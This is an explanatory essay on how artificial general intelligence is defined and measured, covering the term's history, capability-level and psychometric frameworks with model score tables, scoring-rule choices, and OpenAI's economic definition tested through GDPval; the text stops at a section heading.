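# Artificial general intelligence as a research target: what the term means, whether human ability is a limit, and whether progress on narrow tasks leads there

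## How general intelligence became a goal of AI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence (AI) system with broad ability, usually judged against a human's. The largest AI companies say they intend to build one. There is much less agreement on what would count, because the main definitions have different requirements and a system can qualify under one definition but not another. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model Astra might be AGI, the journalist George Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived years earlier, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

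### Narrow and general systems

A narrow AI system performs well only on the task, or small family of tasks, that its makers built it for. The usual example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. AlphaZero, a later program from Google, is a little less narrow because it reached superhuman strength at go, chess and shogi. *AI as IA* (2025) classifies both as "domain-specific" superintelligences, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for systems that vastly surpass people in one area and have no use outside it.

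How well a system performs is therefore separate from how many kinds of task it handles. Musser illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, and the first large language models (programs that learn from and produce text), which were barely articulate but would attempt almost any subject. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want a good deal of both performance and generality.

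Generality is also a matter of degree. Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term AGI, concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problems than at others.

### Where the name came from

General intelligence has been a goal of AI research since the field began. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that learning and every other part of intelligence could, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a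 well-chosen group might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They saw the main obstacle as people's inability to write programs that made full use of the computers they had, rather than the computers' speed or memory.

In a 1958 speech quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), Herbert Simon expected that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future." Many of his contemporaries predicted it would take twenty years, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). No one built such machines, and funding nearly disappeared in what researchers call an AI winter. By the 1990s, much of the field had turned to specific problems whose results it could verify and sell.

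The words "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, in a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was worried about what would happen once a country could run its factories and armies without people, and in *Nanotechnology and International Security* he needed a name for the kind of AI that would make this possible. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for a human mind in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. What mattered was whether they could replace people at jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. (Burnell and colleagues, who credit Gubrud with the first use, drop the words "industrial or military"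 when they quote him, which makes the definition sound more abstract than it was.)

Hardly anyone noticed, and the term was invented again around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of chapters by researchers who still wanted to build broadly capable machines. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001. A chapter draft from the period, Yudkowsky (2002), *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists the forthcoming book as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

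Goertzel had considered the term "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using, but saw two problems with it. First, its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed an odd name for a system like Deep Blue. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one, and Goertzel was asking a different question.

*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) said that AGI work differed from ordinary AI research in explicitly aiming to engineer general intelligence in the short term. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said that a main goal had also been to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He recalled realising at the first AGI workshop, held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, how many researchers wanted to build general intelligence but kept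 quiet about it for fear of harming their reputations. A yearly conference followed from 2008, and he kept it open to every technical approach, so the term AGI referred to a goal rather than a method.

People who were in the field at the time remember the new name, "artificial general intelligence", differently. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that it expressed frustration with projects like Deep Blue and was an attempt to return to the original aim. Joanna Bryson, now at the Hertie School in Germany, saw it as a pejorative term that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited problems. She points out that some of those problems, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence,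 which is evidence against treating narrow work as a simple detour.

The goal has also narrowed since then. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with physical objects, and Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI gradually dropped physical tasks. The definitions came to cover only mental tasks, and then only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

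### Neighbouring terms

Writers often use AGI interchangeably with three other terms that mean different things.

The concept of *human-level machine intelligence* appears mostly in surveys, which call it "high-level machine intelligence". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined it as a machine that could work in most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues set a far higher bar in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that does a job superbly but costs more than the worker fails that test. But because the definition refers to machines in the plural, a very large collection of narrow systems would seem to pass, even though none of them would be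 an AGI.

The term *transformative AI* defines AI by its effect, without specifying its abilities. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 at the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system might lack many human abilities, and an AGI that nobody used would change very little.

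*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is a general system that far exceeds human ability at virtually all tasks people care about. I. J. Good described an early version in 1965, a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Some theorists instead define ASI as a region on a mathematical scale. On the two dimensions above, ASI is AGI with much higher performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI.

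These differences matter for anyone reading a forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from people using different definitions, but that plenty remains when they use the same one.

### How developers build today's systems

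Current claims about AGI concern systems built around a large language model. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these models.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's connections to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting the next word correctly in a legal judgment or a chemistry paper requires some grasp of law or chemistry, so the model gains wide knowledge, though nobody has yet trained it to use that knowledge for any particular purpose.

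The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that an answer is correct or a program runs. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which has helped most in those two subjects.

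Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets it plan and act over many steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

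### Tests, baselines and the meaning of "human level"

Researchers measure these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum. To interpret a score, researchers compare it with a human baseline, the score that a group of people gets on the same tasks.

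A comparison with human ability depends on which people are meant. One expert replied to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire that they could not say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had also explained "most professions", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant subject average about 70%. The best models were scoring 85 to 88% when Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared the two in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). Burnell and colleagues would instead compare models with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Against that group, a model with a much lower score could still look impressive.

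Romero and colleagues would rather compare machines with everyone alive. They give each test question a difficulty level

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base that they fit for each ability. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has level 2. The trouble is that nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore ask a language model to estimate p from the results of narrower groups, allowing for things like age, schooling, health and language. Their best version made small errors when they used it to predict a whole sample's results from a subgroup's, but nobody can yet run the same check for the world as a whole. For what it is worth, they find that current AI stands higher on knowledge, relative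 to people, than on other abilities.

The time and tools people are given affect a comparison with human ability as much as the choice of people does. RE-Bench, a set of six machine-learning research tasks, gave its human participants eight hours and let them use AI tools. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR set the bar for success at the average score of participants who worked for seven to nine hours, and warned that the AI tools may have raised it. "Human level" there means a skilled person with a full working day and an AI assistant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, requires developers to disclose the participants' expertise, the time they had, and whether they could use the internet.

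The machine's tools raise the same difficulty. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, built-in tools included, because testing the model alone reveals little about how the product will perform in use. They admit that this has the awkward effect of making a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it during the test, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

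Even a fair comparison between a machine and people on one test may not indicate much about how they compare on other tasks. People who do well on one set of mental tasks tend to do well on others, so a person's bar exam result is some evidence of their other abilities. Mitchell warns against drawing the same inference from a machine's result. AI systems tend to be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, a difference that is lost when they are given a single label of "human level".

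### What the definitions leave open

Naming the comparison group settles what a claim means, but not whether human ability is any kind of limit. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and Gubrud expected in 1997 that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, since a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it without twenty years of schooling. Evidence is needed to determine whether machines reach a ceiling near the level of the most capable people.

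It is also unclear whether progress on narrow tasks leads to general ability. Deep Blue's skill at chess did not carry over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code might make a model better at other tasks too, or it might improve only its mathematics and coding.

The answers bear on risk. Gubrud thought that real AI systems would be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would bypass human equivalence instead of stopping there. If he was right, people may have to control machines whose mix of strengths and weaknesses is unlike any person's, and it is unclear how much of what they know about supervising one another would still apply.

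## AGI as matching the range of human mental abilities

One way to make "broad ability" precise is to list people's mental abilities and check whether a machine matches people on each one. The case for this approach is that humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century devising tests that distinguish mental abilities.

The idea predates current models. *AI Evaluation* (2014) discussed testing AI by ability instead of by task, and defined a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well across a range of information-processing tasks. Abilities are harder to measure than task performance because they can't be observed directly. A psychologist, for example, infers working memory from how well someone repeats a list of digits backwards, and that inference may not hold for a machine.

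### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), is the best-known attempt to grade machines against people. It reviews nine existing definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so it should not require consciousness or human-like understanding. It should cover both performance and generality. It should require mental tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. A system should qualify once it can do the work, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Testers should choose tasks that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score. Finally, the definition should include stages on the way to AGI as well as the endpoint.

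The result is a table with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. These are its entries as of the 2024 revision:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Crowds of people working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
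| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a model's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is placed at a level if it performs at that level on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

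Rival definitions of AGI fit at different levels of the scheme. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, closest to Virtuoso AGI, and the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI at Emerging. Some of the dispute about AGI is therefore about which level should count as AGI. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by the term. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses that level as the threshold, but describes it as the ability of the median human, which is an easier standard than Morris and colleagues' median skilled adult.

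The scheme doesn't include a test. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count, whether any are compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Without those choices, two people can disagree about which row of the table a model belongs in.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, consider the table a valuable starting point but object to treating generality as a binary property. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know the degree. The table puts AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, in the same cell as AlphaZero, which mastered three board games. They instead use six grades. G.0 means no ability in any domain, G.1 a single task, G.2 a family of related tasks such as board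 games, G.3 several different domains, G.4 most domains of human thought, and G.5 all of them.

The objection applies to the table but less to the text around it. There, Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which is already a matter of degree. Six grades are also still coarse, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give G.3 to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could operate a computer.

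### The ten domains of "A Definition of AGI"

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues supplied the list of tasks that the levels lacked. They count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

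The theory rests on factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people, find groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together, and infer a common ability behind each group. Decades of this work produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major individual intelligence tests now follow this hierarchy. Kevin McGrew, who merged the theory's two parent models, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

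*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses the ten domains to model how people and AI affect each other's thinking. According to the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's list of sixteen broad abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. Each domain is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

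| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
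| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the thirty points that separate the two models came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked altogether, and another thirteen from reasoning and mathematics. Long-term memory storage did not move. Neither model could carry what it learned in one conversation into the next, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this "amnesia" is perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. (Why AI abilities are so uneven is a separate question, which bears on whether narrow progress adds up.)

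These scores are less precise than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not a fixed dataset, and expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to game, but two graders can reach different totals, and the paper gives no margin of error for the 57. A person with full marks would also be rather unusual. The knowledge questions include the geometry of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" across all the domains, not simply someone with a degree.

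The equal weights are also a choice, as they acknowledge. McGrew's list treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. Merging them here, so that nine domains counted equally, would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 61. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a bigger change. It also starts from CHC theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of its generality score, because it considers having a body central to human thinking. A program with perfect reasoning and no body could never score above 50% on that scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that people who choose the tests, weights and pass mark should disclose those choices, because the choices are designed to produce a verdict on AI and CHC theory was not.

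On the definition's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models have since overtaken both. The score has not settled arguments about those newer models, even among its creators. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. Co-author Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered no definition, but according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then turned to ten different requirements from a bet.

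### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is 0 because a single 0 makes the product 0. Its minimum score is also 0. If the pass mark for AGI is 80, the system qualifies only under the arithmetic mean.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they note that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would be seriously impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Their pass mark of 100% also avoids the problem. No domain can earn more than full marks, so a mean of 100% requires full marks in every domain, and all three rules agree at that point. Below 100%, the choice of rule affects how close a system appears to be to AGI and whether it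 would qualify under a lower pass mark, such as 90%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the mean gives too rosy a picture, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ,

AGI_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, weak scores count for more: at 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, at −1 the harmonic mean, and as p heads towards minus infinity only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 by this measure, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (He worked from a slightly earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5 had 58.)

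Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, but the true value is 0 because the model scores 0 for memory storage. He gets 16 because he replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth to stop a single zero from making the mean zero. A floor a million times smaller would give a mean of about 4. His combined score of 24 depends much less on the floor.

The strict rules have some merit. If a future model scored 30 for memory storage and otherwise matched GPT-5, its mean would be 60 instead of 57, but its geometric mean would be about 54 instead of 0. The larger difference seems closer to how much more useful the model would be. Fourati's other evidence is weaker. He points out that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than its score of 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But a score on one hard benchmark need not equal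 a measure of general ability, and a different benchmark would have given a different match.

The result of a strict rule also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech, two-thirds for its voice, and zero for phonetics, rhythm and music. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within that domain, the score drops to almost zero. With enough subdivisions, nearly everyone has a zero somewhere. A tone-deaf professor would get one for musical judgement, and a blind person would get several, yet nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. So a strict rule needs an argument about which abilities are essential to general intelligence, and memory is a much better candidate than rhythm.

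Another option is to count how many tasks or domains a system passes. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does this for superintelligence, using the share of task families in which a system beats groups of experts by a statistically clear margin. Morris and colleagues' "most tasks" is also a count, but they never specified what share qualifies as "most". The system with nine scores of 90 would pass nine domains out of ten, which may or may not be enough.

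### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg from the levels paper, avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Their March 2026 framework lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others.

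The list differs from the CHC one because it draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models as well as test scores. It has separate entries for learning, attention and social cognition. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, and Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately for every faculty. GPT-5 lost seven points under the CHC definition by scoring 3 out of 10 for speed, but that score would not count against it here.

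Their protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, stay out of public view, vary in format and in difficulty for humans, and undergo an independent audit.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools.
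3. Testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile with the uncertainty around each.

This sample is often easier to beat than the skilled adults in the levels paper. A model that translates Latin badly would outperform nearly everyone in the sample, but might rank in the bottom half of people who can read Latin.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, and that a system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample. The second standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because most people are below the median on at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true share is higher,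 but it is still well under half. A machine could therefore fail this test and still have a better set of abilities than a typical person.

The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues did not score any real ones because they think too many existing benchmarks are public and that benchmarks have large gaps in their coverage of several faculties. To help fill these gaps, they launched a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, offering $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build their tests and try them on a range of leading models, with results due on 1 June.

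The competition produced a collection of candidate benchmarks. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes how one entrant built the Optimizer Benchmark for the executive functions track. According to this account, the contest was motivated by how hard it is to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data. Entries like this help with stage one of the protocol, but a profile also needs the human sample, which is slower and more expensive to collect.

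Google DeepMind has since used Kaggle to test for unreliability, which a percentile can hide. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a benchmark of 544 prompts in November 2026. The benchmark checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model could have an excellent average and still fail this test, and for many jobs the failures would matter more than the average.

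### Whether tests made for people work on machines

All of these proposals assume that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures the ability it is meant to measure. For people, part of the evidence for this is the pattern of correlations between test scores that CHC theory summarises. That pattern comes from testing people, so it may not hold for language models. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychometric tests may lack validity for computing systems, and said that researchers should check whether a test is suitable before using it.

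The scores for working memory suggest that the worry is justified. A short list of words is hard for a person to remember because they have to hold it in mind, but a language model has the list in its input the whole time it is answering. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues partly blame its "imprecise working memory" for its trouble with long documents and proofreading, and they note that GPT-5's improvement on long texts appears under reading rather than working memory. The items for textual working memory did not detect whatever caused GPT-4's problems.

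Some evidence points the other way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found many AI capabilities to be highly correlated with the computing power used in pretraining. So, as with people, models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. But this could just mean that bigger training runs improve everything, and it would not show that AI abilities divide up the same way human ones do.

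In reply, Hendrycks and colleagues say that they test many narrow abilities separately so that a system's strengths don't mask its weaknesses. They also usually treat passing a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability. Burnell and colleagues answer that their framework concerns what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. They expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines and that machines will have others that people lack, so they call their list a starting point. They also concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. This is probably the most important gap. If a low score for attention reliably predicted that a model would fail at certain jobs, it would matter much less whether machine "attention" resembled the human kind.

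Contamination is a more familiar problem. A model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training data, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes train on such material to raise their scores. Psychological tests are especially exposed because researchers have written about them for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar but distinct ones. Burnell and colleagues prefer private tests, with an outside auditor so that others can trust the results. Private tests protect better against memorised answers, but they give up one attraction of the CHC definition, that anyone can check a score.

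### Tools that stand in for a missing ability

The frameworks disagree most clearly about systems that use a tool to make up for a missing ability. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and in their view fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Search retrieves facts from a database, which is different from learning from past experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's connections as it gains experience.

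Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system together with its tools. They judge its memory by how much it retains, for how long and how accurately, regardless of how it stores the information. But if a system looks up historical events on the internet during a test of memory for history, they consider the test a measure of its ability to search. They would decide such cases test by test, and would at least give the human participants the same tools.

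A model that keeps good notes could pass a memory test in one framework, while supporters of the other would say that the notes only hide its lack of long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a related ambiguity in the CHC definition, which does not state whether a system need only perform well when prompted.

Some of this disagreement is about values, since a person may care about what a product can do or about what kind of mind it has. But Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that workarounds will fail on long tasks, which researchers can test. They could give a note-keeping system a job lasting several weeks, correct it along the way, and see whether it remembers and applies the corrections without a reminder as well as a person who starts the same job on the same day. If the system kept up, it would be hard to identify a disadvantage caused by its missing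 memory.

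## AGI as doing most economically valuable work

Unlike the definitions in the previous section, which start from abilities, OpenAI's starts from jobs. Its 2018 charter uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has kept that wording but has also used others. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, refers only to "automated systems", and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the much looser "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

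The charter definition is attractive because people can apply it without a theory of intelligence. A client who wants their accounts in order doesn't care whether a memory test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. The definition also concerns something people would notice, because a machine that could do most paid work would threaten jobs and wages, while one with a high score for reasoning might not. Anyone can look up the tasks in each occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and the government also publishes what each occupation pays.

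### What counts as "most" work

Several words in the definition, especially "most", need more detail before anyone could apply it. "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs constant supervision, but the charter doesn't define how much supervision is too much. "Outperform" could mean doing better work, or doing equally good work faster or more cheaply.

A hypothetical law firm does ten kinds of task. A system does seven of them better than the staff, including filing, scheduling and transcription. Those seven take up 55 of every 100 hours worked and pay $20 an hour. People are still better at negotiating, advising clients and arguing in court, which take up the other 45 hours and pay $60 an hour.

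| Way of counting | Tasks the system does better | Tasks people do better | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Hours in every 100 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Wages for those hours | $1,100 | $2,700 | 29% |

The system outperforms people at most of the firm's work if the work is measured by number of tasks or by hours, but not if it is measured by wages. Wages seem to be the closest measure of "economically valuable" work, though they leave out unpaid work such as raising children.

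If the firm hands the seven tasks over to the system, it will stop paying $20 an hour for them, and their price will fall towards the cost of running the system. The system's share of the work, measured by what the firm now pays, will drop from 29% towards zero, even though the system is as good as before. So it matters whether the list of work stays fixed. A system could pass on a list from 2018 while people still had plenty of paid work that didn't exist then. If the list keeps changing, a system might never pass, because people would keep moving to whatever it couldn't do. A fixed list seems more workable, since the result would depend only on the system, but the charter doesn't specify one.

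The charter also makes no exception for physical labour, which includes much valuable work, such as nursing, building and farming. Nearly all the tests leave it out, and they cover computer work unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared tests of AI agents with lists of human occupations and skills, and found that agent development is concentrated outside the areas with most of the labour and economic value. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it would be a mistake to test a representative range of work. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, so they test fields like chip design, finance and law and skip government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Their test may be useful to an investor, but it covers too few sectors to show whether AI can do *most* economically valuable work.

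### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). These are the occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector, among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based 1,320 tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

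Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's work with the professional's, with neither labeled. On a public subset of 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A later update put the top model at roughly 74%. These figures include ties, so a score just over 50% doesn't mean that a model outperforms people.

The score also gives every task equal weight, as the first row of the law firm's table does. In the public subset, the median task is worth about $175 in wages but the mean is about $398, because a few long tasks are worth far more than the rest. Models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and did steadily worse on longer ones. Weighting the tasks by wages would therefore probably lower the score.

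Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves if a professional checks its work and redoes the task when the model's version isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time a professional needs to review the result, w is the share of comparisons the model wins, and H is the time the professional would need to do the task alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than a person, and won 39% of the time. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been better off working alone.

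The formula is too strict about GPT-5's losing products, many of which graders considered usable. But it also leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes, which graders found in about 3% of GPT-5's failures. Either way, most of the potential saving disappears once somebody has to check the work, which is a good reason for the charter to require autonomy.

OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls this an odd omission for a model the company suggested might be AGI. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran an adapted version of GDPval and rated Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale for Elo, a rating system from chess, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. It doesn't measure how either model compares with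 a professional.

### Tests of whole projects and workflows

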